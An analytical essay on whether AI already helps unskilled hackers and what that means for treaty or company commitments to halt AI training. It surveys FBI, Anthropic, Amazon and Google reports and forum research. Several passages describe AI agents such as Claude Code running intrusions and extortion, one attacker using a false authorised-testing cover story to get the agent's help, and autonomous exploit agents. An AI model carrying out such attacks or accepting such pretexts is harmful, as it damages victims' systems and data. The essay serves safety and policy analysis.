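# Is AI already helping novice hackers, and can a training halt still be tied to it?

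## Novice attackers, AI uplift and conditional training halts

A conditional training halt is an agreement to stop training more powerful AI models once a stated condition is met. Governments could write one into a treaty, and AI developers could adopt one themselves. Some proposals would trigger the halt when AI gives real help with cyberattacks to people who lack the skills to carry them out alone. Many more people would like to steal from a bank than know how to break into its network, so AI that supplies the missing knowledge could greatly increase the number of attackers.

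AI may already be giving unskilled attackers real help. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that connects AI models to hacking software so that the models carry out an intrusion step by step. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI judged that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and runs on models companies already offer to the public. If unskilled attackers are already getting real help, it is unclear what a promise to halt training at that point still requires.

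### What novices could do before AI

A novice attacker is someone who could not carry out a particular attack with their own skills. A person who can trick a colleague into revealing a password may still be a novice at writing ransomware, the software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hackers call novices "script kiddies" or "skids" because they run scripts that other people wrote.

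Novices were doing damage long before chatbots. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how this came about. In the 1980s, a very small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and used them to break into corporate and government networks. The web brought in more people in the 1990s, including apprentices who ran other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. People then began selling tools, but these were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers operate them. Eventually it became more profitable to sell the tools and the help together as a service. This trade in ready-made attack tools, stolen access and hosting is called cybercrime-as-a-service. Different groups now specialise in different parts of the attack chain, the sequence of steps from first access to the theft or damage. For example, one group breaks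 in and sells the access, and another rents out networks of hijacked computers.

The trade in cybercrime services is durable. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of a market for programs that hide malware from antivirus tools, cites Akyazi's eleven-year study of one large forum, where supply and demand held steady after police or others took down major marketplaces. It also cites research by van Wegberg and colleagues, who found that plug-and-play criminal services substantially lower the technical barrier to cybercrime. Good sales are weak evidence that a criminal product works. One service that disguised malicious Android apps earned between $5,100 and $61,160 in six months although its work was mediocre.

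Novices may be able to buy less than the phrase "as a service" suggests. *Entanglement* (2022) describes two studies that counted adverts for such services on underground forums and found few. One explanation is that criminals struggle to outsource the most important parts of a crime. Another is that much of the work needs no secrecy, so criminals can hire ordinary freelancers who may not know what they are building.

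The 2016 breach of Uber is an example of attackers paying for help. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes how two criminals paid a programmer for a script that tested leaked logins. The script found more than 100,000 that worked, and the criminals had used two sets of logins when the police arrested them. Sanabria, who writes about security, concludes that the world has too many easy targets and too few attackers to exploit them. One case cannot prove that, but if he is right, a shortage of attackers and of their time has protected many victims better than a shortage of skill has.

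### Four kinds of uplift

The baseline is what a novice can achieve with scripts, hired help and the internet but no AI. Uplift is how much more a similar person achieves with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Nobody can watch the same person attack the same target for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers compare two groups, one with AI and one without.

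Researchers can report uplift as a ratio or a difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a ratio, *U* = HAI/H, which divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone. A value of 1 means no uplift. If success rises from 1 person in 100 to 5, the ratio is 5 and the difference is 4 percentage points. If it rises from 40 to 60, the ratio is only 1.5 but the difference is 20 points. The ratio can't be calculated when nobody succeeds without AI, because that would mean dividing by zero, and this is the case that worries people most.

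There is a further question of what the groups do better. AI might help people in four ways:

- New ability: they succeed at an attack that was otherwise impossible for them.
- Speed: they do what they could already do, but faster.
- Scale: they do it to more victims.
- Entry: they start at all, where otherwise they would have stayed out.

Reports on ARTEX contain all four kinds of claim, often together. The FBI says that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours (speed) and that small groups can run several campaigns at once (scale). In WOKV's *What is ARTEX*, an ABC News explainer, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says that would-be hackers once had the intent without the skill, and that now "you only need the intent" (entry and ability). He also says that the tools find no new kinds of flaw. They can still give a person new ability,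 since a known technique may have been beyond that person's skill.

Claims about scale need care because attempted attacks are much easier to multiply than successful ones. Microsoft saw ARTEX make more than 111,000 login attempts against 327 accounts in one day, and none succeeded. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that a figure of 2,250 organisations in one campaign counts attempted access, though other coverage presented it as successful access.

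A hypothetical experiment shows how much the four kinds can differ. Researchers build mock online shops, most of them badly maintained and one well defended. They recruit 200 people who cannot program and give each of them 60 hours and a ready-made attack kit like those criminals sell. Half of the recruits also get a chatbot.

| Result | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
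| People who broke into any badly maintained shop | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | New ability: none |
| People who broke into the well-defended shop | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | New ability: none |
| Hours per break-in | 20 | 5 | Speed: fourfold |
| Shops broken into, all people together | 120 | 480 | Scale: fourfold |
| People who chose to start | Not measured | Not measured | Entry: unknown |

In this example, AI quadruples the amount of hacking novices do without teaching them to do anything they couldn't already do. The increase comes entirely from speed. In 60 hours, a novice can break into three shops at 20 hours each, or twelve with AI at 5 hours each. The experiment can't measure whether AI leads more people to start hacking, because the researchers told all 200 participants to begin.

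Outside the laboratory, AI can also affect how many people attempt a crime, which multiplies its other effects. The number of victims is roughly the number of people who try, times the share who succeed, times the victims per successful attacker. Suppose that 100 people in a town would try this crime without AI, and that the chatbot's ease tempts another 100. Even if the share who succeed stays at 40%, an increase from 3 to 12 victims per successful attacker would mean an eightfold rise in total victims, from 100 × 0.4 × 3 = 120 to 200 × 0.4 × 12 = 960.

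The choice of baseline can change the result just as much. If neither group has the ready-made kit, 5 people might get in without the chatbot and 40 with it, because the chatbot supplies what the kit used to. The same chatbot would then show an eightfold gain in new ability, but only because the researchers left out a kit that real novices can buy.

A test can also fail to show uplift because the task is too easy without AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the laboratory procedure, which left AI little room to help. The paper recommends adding obstacles, such as limited time or mislabelled samples, and basing the test on an explicit description of the attacker. Without that description, a designer could choose obstacles that make uplift of almost any size appear.

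Control groups without AI are also getting hard to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests on chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. Both would make uplift look smaller than it is, and the problem isn't specific to biology.

One response is to stop looking for people without AI and instead measure marginal uplift, the help a new model adds beyond what existing models and tools already provide. This suits a developer deciding whether to release one more model. It is less suited to triggering a halt, because every released model joins the baseline for the next one. Each model could add a small amount and pass the test while the total help available to novices grew large.

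### How a halt trigger works

A halt trigger has a condition, a way to measure whether the condition holds, and an obligation that follows if it does. Most of the thinking behind such triggers comes from "if-then commitments". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes their form: if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example about novices, though it concerns weapons of mass destruction rather than hacking. If a model can meaningfully help novices make such weapons, the developer tightens security, controls deployment and monitors use.

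The condition for a halt is a capability threshold, a level of model ability written down in advance. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests that the danger should go beyond what society already faces, be hard to mitigate, and carry either a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of losses above $100 billion. His two candidates for cyber are AI that lifts a middling state programme to the level of the top intelligence services, and AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable new flaws. Neither is about novices. A trigger that fires when AI helps novices is therefore well below the level he had in mind, and was always likely to fire early.

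Ideally, the measurement would be an experiment like the one with the shops, in which determined people without expertise attempt the real task with the AI model and a control group attempts it without. The Carnegie Endowment calls that impractical for weapons and describes a descending series of cheaper substitutes, down to quizzes that test a model's knowledge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), drawing on work by Righetti, reports that a model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not necessarily mean it is dangerous. Righetti would therefore start from evidence that would convince policymakers to pause, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and work backwards to tests that are practical to run.

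Company commitments mostly require safeguards (the refusals, filters and account bans that developers use to stop misuse) and call for a pause only if the safeguards are not ready. Scholefield and colleagues propose a stricter treaty. It would require audits of every model above a set amount of training computation, and if government testing bodies found an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that the model's development paused. Malicious use is among the risks that count, so novice hacking could trigger a pause if the testers judged it grave enough, but nothing in the text singles it out. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a shorter version from Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit where two of the three work, ties the pause to the point where AI comes too close to escaping human control.

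Halting training and restricting release are different measures, though people often confuse them. Under a release restriction, the developer holds back a finished model, limits who may use it or adds safeguards. A training halt stops people from making the next model and leaves finished ones alone. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of computation. People could keep using existing systems under the ban, because the paper judges that those systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If somebody did build a catastrophically dangerous system, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run it. The paper argues that this may be prohibitively difficult, and that not training such a model would be far cheaper.

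*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, which discusses another treaty proposal, also gives a reason to halt now or soon without waiting for any condition to be met. It calls a plan to approach the danger point and then stop a gamble, because nobody knows where that point is.

### The argument against the trigger

The doubt about a halt tied to novice hacking comes down to four steps:

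1. Novices already have uplift from AI.
2. That uplift comes from models that developers have already released.
3. A halt on training cannot take those models back.
4. So a trigger that fires on novice uplift is useless.

Whether AI gives novices uplift depends on the kind of uplift, and the evidence conflicts. Hughes and colleagues studied discussions of AI on underground forums and found that AI had not significantly reduced the skill barrier. Low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. The FBI says that ARTEX lowers the barrier. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the researchers' latest data stop on 10 July 2026 and the FBI dates the abuse of ARTEX from August.

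The FBI's notice supports the argument about where the help comes from. The most common models on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled were Chinese, above all a cheap family from DeepSeek. ARTEX's creator took down the original in October, but copies, adaptations and a commercial edition are still circulating.

Strictly, only the help from open-weight models cannot be taken back, since anyone can download and run their files. A developer can ban accounts or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but that would be a release restriction, which a training halt would not require. A halt can only stop models that nobody has trained yet, so calling it "useless" because novices already have help assumes that its purpose was to remove that help.

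## The case that low-skill attackers already gain from AI

The strongest evidence that AI already helps novices comes from companies that can see what attackers do. An AI developer can read what people asked its models to do. A cloud provider or security company sometimes finds an attacker's plans and notes on a server that the attacker left open.

These companies claim that AI now lets people with little skill carry out attacks that used to take an expert or a team. A few solid cases would prove that this happens, however the companies picked them, but proving that it is common would take far more evidence. Both also require showing that the attacker lacked the skill, because an expert who uses AI to save time can leave much the same trail as a novice who couldn't have carried out the attack without it.

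### Attackers who seemed to depend on AI

In its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write ransomware. Anthropic said the seller was based in the UK and had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a tool that hid programs from antivirus software. The ransomware locked files on the victim's computer and on shared drives, and it deleted the copies that Windows keeps for recovery.

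Anthropic's analysts concluded that, without Claude, the seller did not appear able to write the encryption or the parts that get past security software, or to fix the program when something broke. If they are right, Claude enabled someone who could not otherwise make ransomware to make it and put it on sale, rather than just speeding up the work.

The analysts inferred the seller's lack of skill from the way the seller used Claude, and nobody tested what the seller could do alone. Such an inference could easily be wrong, because skilled people can also rely heavily on AI. In a case from the same month, a Russian-speaking developer also relied heavily on Claude to write malware, yet the analysts credited this person with strong knowledge of the inner workings of Windows. The analysts presumably told the two people apart by how much each seemed to understand, and outsiders cannot check that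 judgement without the conversations.

It is also unclear how much harm the seller did. Anthropic analysed the ransomware and called it capable, but gave no count of buyers or victims. The buyers may have gained little from AI, since criminals were already selling ransomware as a service. The seller clearly gained, because AI let them enter a business that used to require a programmer. Anthropic banned the account and added ways to detect people using Claude to produce or modify malware.

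Anthropic had better evidence of skill in a case of fraud rather than hacking. North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities to help fund its weapons programmes. These workers used to train for years at elite universities, but Anthropic found operators who could not build simple parts of a web page or write a professional message in English without Claude. Its simulated examples of their questions include how to use Outlook and what an emoticon meant. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding down a job, and public reporting placed such workers at Fortune 500 companies.

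Employers outside Anthropic accepted this work and paid for it, so the case is good evidence that AI can substitute for technical skill over months. It does not apply directly to hacking, because an employer explains what it wants and gives the worker access to its systems, while a network's owner tries to keep the attacker out.

### One person doing the work of a team

The largest attack in Anthropic's August 2025 account involved at least 17 organisations in about a month, among them healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker used Claude Code, an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task itself instead of only giving advice. Claude Code searched for weakly protected systems, helped during live break-ins and sorted the stolen data. It also analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged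 from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

Anthropic claimed that one person working by hand would have found such attacks harder and slower, but it did not claim that this attacker lacked skill. The attacker had given Claude Code standing instructions with preferred methods, target priorities and a cover story about authorised security testing, which suggests some experience. The case is evidence that AI increased the attacker's speed and scale, and it would be a mistake to count the 17 victims as the work of a novice.

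The best-supported judgement of an attacker's skill comes from the security team at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, who broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, in over 55 countries. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, or about 15 firewalls a day. The firewalls had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second check of identity, and Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves.

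Amazon rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, based on attack plans, victims' details and source code that the attacker had left on an unprotected server. In their notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures, either because the victim had fixed the flaw or because the flaw did not apply to the victim's version of the software. The AI services produced technically accurate instructions, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan and could not work out why an attack had failed.

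That low-to-medium-skill attacker still did serious damage. In several organisations, the attacker got into the central directory of user accounts and copied the full database of credentials. They also went after backup systems, which is often a step towards ransomware. They gave a commercial AI service the complete internal layout of one victim's network, including working logins, and asked for a plan to get into machines they had not yet reached.

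It is less clear that AI gave this attacker a new ability. Amazon says the attacker could already run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, and that when well-protected victims kept the attacker out, the attacker moved on to easier targets. Amazon believes a campaign this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. Some of that help was for sale before AI, as when Uber's attackers hired a programmer. Here AI replaced the programmer and also wrote the plans, the tools and the reports, at a price one person could afford. For a weakly defended organisation, the difference between a skilled attacker and a persistent one with AI may not matter much.

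The figure of 600 is the number of devices. Amazon found clusters of firewalls that seemed to belong to a single large organisation or to a company managing networks for others, so fewer than 600 organisations were affected.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic made the boldest version of the claim in September 2026, writing in a heading of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. As evidence, it cites three kinds of operator, namely a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), a set of financially motivated criminals and a state spy.

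Of the three, the hacktivist is the closest to a novice. In spring 2026, one French-speaking person used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist broke into at least 14. The hacktivist stole 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members, and combined it with tens of millions of rows that included data from earlier leaks. The hacktivist then published a search service on the dark web where people could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. The campaign lasted a month and used stolen access to Claude.

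Anthropic says that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats, but it does not explain how it judged this hacktivist's skill level. Some details suggest a more skilled person. The hacktivist built a custom scanning tool and managed a set of AI agents. The main way in was a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the resulting attack worked on at least four sites. Claude helped develop and debug that attack, but Anthropic does not say whether the person or the model found the flaw. The hacktivist could be a novice whose abilities AI greatly extended, or a capable programmer who no longer needed colleagues.

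The other two examples are weaker evidence about novices. Anthropic considers the spy's activity consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, and Anthropic describes them as advanced. Other operators in the same publication were young but had some training. Two members of a Chinese group that targeted about fifty organisations were computing undergraduates, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

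The ShinyHunters cases support the argument in one respect, because operators often gave the AI a general goal, such as finding everything a stolen login could open, and left the details to it. Anthropic's analysts think that many of them did not understand the systems they were inside. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Working out an unfamiliar network used to be a large part of a hacker's skill. If an attacker can hand that work to AI, so can a novice, at least when the network is badly protected.

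Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. It has no comparison group, so it relies on its analysts' experience of what such campaigns used to require. The analysts probably know roughly how many people a large data theft once took, but they have much less evidence of what a particular stranger could have done without AI.

Every cyber case in Anthropic's account involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Across all categories of misuse, only one case involved the company's strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class. That case was illicit distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic points to the safeguards on the stronger models, but limited access may also be part of the explanation, since the company was still studying its most capable model's hacking ability in June, before a wider release. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detected.

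So the models that helped in these cases were not the most capable ones. At least one criminal expected more from a better model. A Russian-speaking extortionist who already had working access to AI attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This is a sign that experienced criminals expect new models to give them additional help, though it does not show that novices would get the same benefit.

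### 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show whether low-skill attackers are becoming more dangerous as a group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written for Anthropic, came closest to measuring that. It analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The selected accounts had enough recorded detail to match against ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. The analysis produced 13,873 observations, and the median account had used AI for 16 different methods.

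Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how much impact the activity had or could have had. Risk formulas usually multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the total zero, but under this method an account with a zero in one part can still have a positive score.

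Suppose each part of the score counts for up to 10 points, and an inexperienced user accidentally gets an AI agent to produce a program that could spread from computer to computer by itself. The user has no bad intent, so the threat part is 0. The model's contribution is 9 and the potential impact is 8. Multiplying the parts gives 0, while adding them gives 17 out of 30. Adding makes sense because Anthropic wants its staff to notice that user. However, an account can then score highly without anyone having attacked anything, and Guru and colleagues say that the scores do not predict whether an attack would succeed.

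The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that attackers are moving towards riskier activity without having to become more skilled. Better detection could also explain the rise, and they acknowledge that it may have contributed. The timing makes this a serious possibility, because in August 2025, shortly before the midpoint of the study, Anthropic announced new detection methods aimed at the kinds of attack it had just found. If those methods worked, a larger share of the accounts caught afterwards would be dangerous even if attackers had not changed.

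The jump from 33% to 56% could also come from a small change in scores. If 23 of every 100 accounts had scored just below the medium-risk cutoff, a gain of a point or two each would be enough.

Use of AI to find user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and use to automate the removal of data rose by 6.2%. Use to develop attack tools fell by 12%, and use for phishing, which tricks people into giving up logins or opening malicious files, fell by 8.6%. The activities that grew come later in an attack, when the attacker already has access. But the shifts are modest, and the median number of methods was 16 in both halves of the year. Guru and colleagues also report that more low- and mid-skill attackers were using AI during live operations, which is the most important finding for novices, but they give no number for it.

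The weak correlation between attackers' technical skill and their risk scores seems to be the most direct statistical support for the case. Skill was originally part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it and compared it with the rest. The correlation was r = 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic takes this to mean that the people who get the most help from AI are not necessarily the more skilled ones.

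The low correlation could have other causes. One of the remaining parts of the score measures how much the model contributed, and experts may need less from it. That would lower their scores and weaken the link between skill and risk even if experts were far more dangerous in practice. The skill ratings are also estimates based on what people did with their accounts, and errors in a rating usually weaken its correlation with anything else. The 0.28 correlation is consistent with the claim that AI helps unskilled attackers a great deal, but it doesn't measure that help.

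The accounts also differ sharply in which parts of an attack they used AI for:

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing the final damage | 22.5% |
| Moving from one machine to others in the network | 6.5% |

Only 54 people used AI to move through a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and this method distinguished high-risk accounts better than any other. Most of the others used AI to prepare, above all by writing malicious programs and making them hard to detect. Criminals already sold both as a service, so a novice may have gained less from that help than the percentages suggest. Moving through a network is harder to buy ready-made because it depends on what the attacker finds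 there. Amazon's firewall attacker had trouble with the same kind of work.

Guru and colleagues think that skill will matter less and less, because the danger lies in the software that attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack. Their example is a suspected state-sponsored group that reached the maximum score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many methods as the group's 30, but the group had connected Claude Code to hacking tools so that the agent could carry out many stages by itself. Building that software takes expertise, but running a copy may take very little. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that free, public frameworks reproduced much of what the group had built. Such copies are probably the most plausible way for expert ability to reach novices.

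### What Google's analysts have seen

Google tracks attackers through its Gemini models, its incident-response firm Mandiant and its research on hacking groups. Its analysts have repeatedly said that AI lowers the barrier to attacks, but few of the cases they describe involve people who clearly lacked skill.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November 2025 that attackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The February 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was less dramatic and described productivity gains in scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Productivity gains are uplift, but they go first to people who already carry out attacks.

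Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day attack that Google believes was developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A group of criminals planned to use this one on a mass scale to get past the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google's analysts had high confidence that AI was involved because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity rating. They did not think the criminals had used Gemini. Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the attack.

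This is impressive evidence of what AI can do, but poor evidence about novices. Google calls the criminals "prominent", and the attack only worked for someone who already had a valid login. Most of Google's other examples of AI-assisted research into flaws involve groups linked to China and North Korea. Google's analysts say that AI lowers the barrier to complex, multi-stage attacks, but they also found that attackers, like everyone else, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting.

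By September the cases involved more automation. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who had broken into one organisation's cloud systems. Using an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of logins in under six hours. Google suspected a financial motive, but the article does not assess the attacker's skill. It reports that Google considers the cost of the best models and of computing power a main barrier for attackers who want to use AI. Novices may therefore be limited by money instead of skill, which helps to explain why people steal access to commercial models.

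John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst for threat intelligence, made a broader claim. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, he says that AI has also benefited attackers' operations. This is an assumption about attackers in general, so it would be true even if experts had gained a great deal and novices almost nothing.

In September Google had not seen criminals use a fully autonomous series of attacks. Two months later it reported the first attacks in which AI found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and launched the attack with no person involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the system compared popular web applications before and after a security fix to find the flaw it repaired, then attacked sites that might not have installed the fix. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment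 and education websites.

An attack that runs without a human may still have needed a skilled person to set it up. This operator ran a system of several agents connected to several AI models, and a note in one file described it as a pilot. Google reported that the notes were in Russian and named the likely targets, but the coverage contains no assessment of the operator's skill.

The free attack frameworks are more relevant to novices. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google attributes part of their popularity to a "low barrier to entry". ynet's Hebrew-language article *גוגל* reports that the makers of one framework designed it specifically for inexperienced hackers, and that attackers used it in a broad wave of scans against organisations in Asia. That doesn't prove novices succeed with it, and Google's analysts describe weaknesses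 in the frameworks, which find and exploit simple flaws and give up stealth for speed, so they leave traces that defenders can recognise.

Google also found many failures. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work. Security staff had to check each one. Some of the people who published them may not have known they were useless, as one would expect if AI gives novices the confidence to write attack code before the ability to test it.

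In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, says he thinks AI is lowering the barrier for everyday criminals while well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations. Hultquist adds, in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, that attackers mostly exploit known, unfixed weaknesses, only faster and on a larger scale. This suits novices, because instructions for exploiting known weaknesses already exist.

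### How common is it?

Anthropic states in its September 2026 publication that its cases are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel. This barely weakens the claim that some low-skill attackers gain from AI, but it means the cases can't be used to estimate how many do. The 832 accounts have a similar problem, because Guru and colleagues needed a detailed record of malicious activity. A novice who met a refusal, or who received code that did not work and gave up after an hour, would rarely have left such a record.

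None of the companies says how many people tried. Suppose ten novices carry out serious attacks with a model's help. The case studies would be the same whether 20 novices had tried or 20,000, but AI would have helped half of them succeed in the first case and only one in 2,000 in the second. Researchers who study criminal forums see more of the people who failed, which may be one reason Hughes and colleagues found so little benefit for low-skilled users.

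The companies are also reporting on themselves or on markets in which they sell something. Anthropic picks the accounts, rates the attackers' skill, designs the score and publishes the result. Misuse of Claude embarrasses Anthropic, but an account of catching it advertises the company's vigilance, and a story about a lone amateur who did a team's work also advertises the model. Google and Amazon sell security services, and Amazon recommends several of its own products on its page about the firewall attacks. These interests don't make the findings false, but they are a reason to prefer claims that others can check.

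Outsiders have confirmed parts of the record. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of the hotel wifi attacks that Anthropic attributes to the Russian spy, and public reporting supports the account of the North Korean workers' jobs. Verizon, the telecoms company, included some of the findings on banned accounts in its annual report on data breaches, although Anthropic had supplied the analysis. Such confirmation shows that attacks and frauds took place, but it cannot show what the people behind them would have managed without AI.

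## The case that AI has changed little for novices

AI developers and security companies mostly write about the attackers they catch. Researchers who read hacking forums see a larger, less impressive crowd of people who ask for free tools, argue about whether to learn programming, and drift away. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI on the forums but very few beginners whom it had turned into hackers. They believe theirs is the first study of AI in the cybercrime underground on this scale, and they advise industry, governments and police not to panic.

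They accept that AI is useful to criminals, but argue that it mostly helps people who already had skills, and that novices had other ways around the skill barrier before AI. If they are right, Anthropic's cases are exceptions, and the condition for a halt that depends on AI helping novices in general has not yet been met.

### Ready-made tools got there first

A novice in 2022 did not have to write malware, because scripts, website templates and guides already circulated on the forums. Their makers sold them while they worked well and gave them away once they worked less well. A program written by a chatbot therefore competes with programs that other criminals have already used, some of them free. If the chatbot's program fails, a novice who can't read code won't know why and has no seller to ask.

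Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that programming was never what held most cybercriminals back. Running a criminal service is mostly dull work, such as dealing with customers, keeping servers online and laundering the proceeds, while police and internet companies try to stop it. An AI that instantly did all of a criminal's programming would save 5% of a 40-hour week if programming took 2 hours, but 75% if it took 30.

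They also doubt that a lack of information keeps people out of hacking. Newcomers join forums for company and for the identity of being a hacker as much as for instruction, and many dislike the idea of talking to an AI instead. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, since it doesn't apply to people who only want money.

The argument that novices could already buy ready-made tools is strongest for crimes where such tools are widely sold, and weaker for work that novices can rarely buy, such as moving through an unfamiliar network. It also covers only whether AI gives novices new abilities, so AI could still help them work faster and at larger scale. Hughes and colleagues themselves expect AI to intensify cybercrime-as-a-service, not replace it.

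### How the Cambridge researchers studied the forums

Hughes and colleagues read forums because they distrust security companies' claims and laboratory tests. Security companies gain from presenting a small experiment by criminals as a major trend. Laboratory tests show what experienced researchers can do with time and equipment, but criminals often ignore attacks that work in a laboratory. They give the example of Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it and rarely appears in real crime.

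The researchers searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts spanning more than 15 years, for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025. That number overstates how much the forums discussed AI, because "prompt" and "model" have many other uses. The researchers then used an open-weight language model to find threads about vibe coding, which means making software by telling an AI what you want and paying little attention to the code. The model classified 97.3% of the threads as being about something else.

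The researchers closely read 3,203 threads, of which the language model had picked out 2,603. Another 300 were sampled at random across forums and dates, and the last 300 were sampled across topics. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours browsing the saved forums directly.

The threads that the language model chose were longer and more detailed than the random ones, and anyone who read only the model's selection would have thought that forum members discussed little except AI programming. In the random threads, other uses of AI were far more common. About one in five of the threads the model chose had nothing to do with AI or vibe coding, which leaves roughly 2,100 relevant threads in just over three years, or fewer than 60 a month across all the forums.

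The language model failed at a finer task that matters more here, which was to mark threads in which somebody described getting past a barrier with AI's help. It marked 106 threads but put almost all of them in the wrong category, so the researchers rightly dropped the categories and relied on their own reading. As a result, there is no count of novices who said AI had got them past a barrier, and the finding about novices rests on the judgement of two people who read a great deal.

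### Help for people who could already code

Most of the success stories on the forums were about ordinary software, mainly for people's day jobs and hobbies. One user spent an hour trying ten existing scripts to sort through email, and none worked. ChatGPT then wrote a working one on the first attempt. AI easily beat ready-made code in that case, so there must be another reason it didn't do the same for beginners writing criminal tools.

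Forum members said part of the reason is that users have to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong. A skilled programmer can find the fault in a chatbot's program and ask for a correction, while a novice can report only that it doesn't work. Skilled users said AI saved them from searching for error messages or looking up commands, though they lost some of that time checking its work. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new flaw or to make malicious programs harder to detect. When one member posted a guide to disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that professional network defenders should celebrate if this was the next generation of threats.

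The researchers had described two possible futures before looking at the evidence. In the milder one, "vibercrime", AI lowers the skill barrier enough to bring in more people, who produce a glut of poor-quality tools they don't understand. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", a single person can buy or build software that does the work of a whole criminal gang. They found traces of both, mostly in spam and advertising schemes. In hacking itself, even the milder change had hardly begun.

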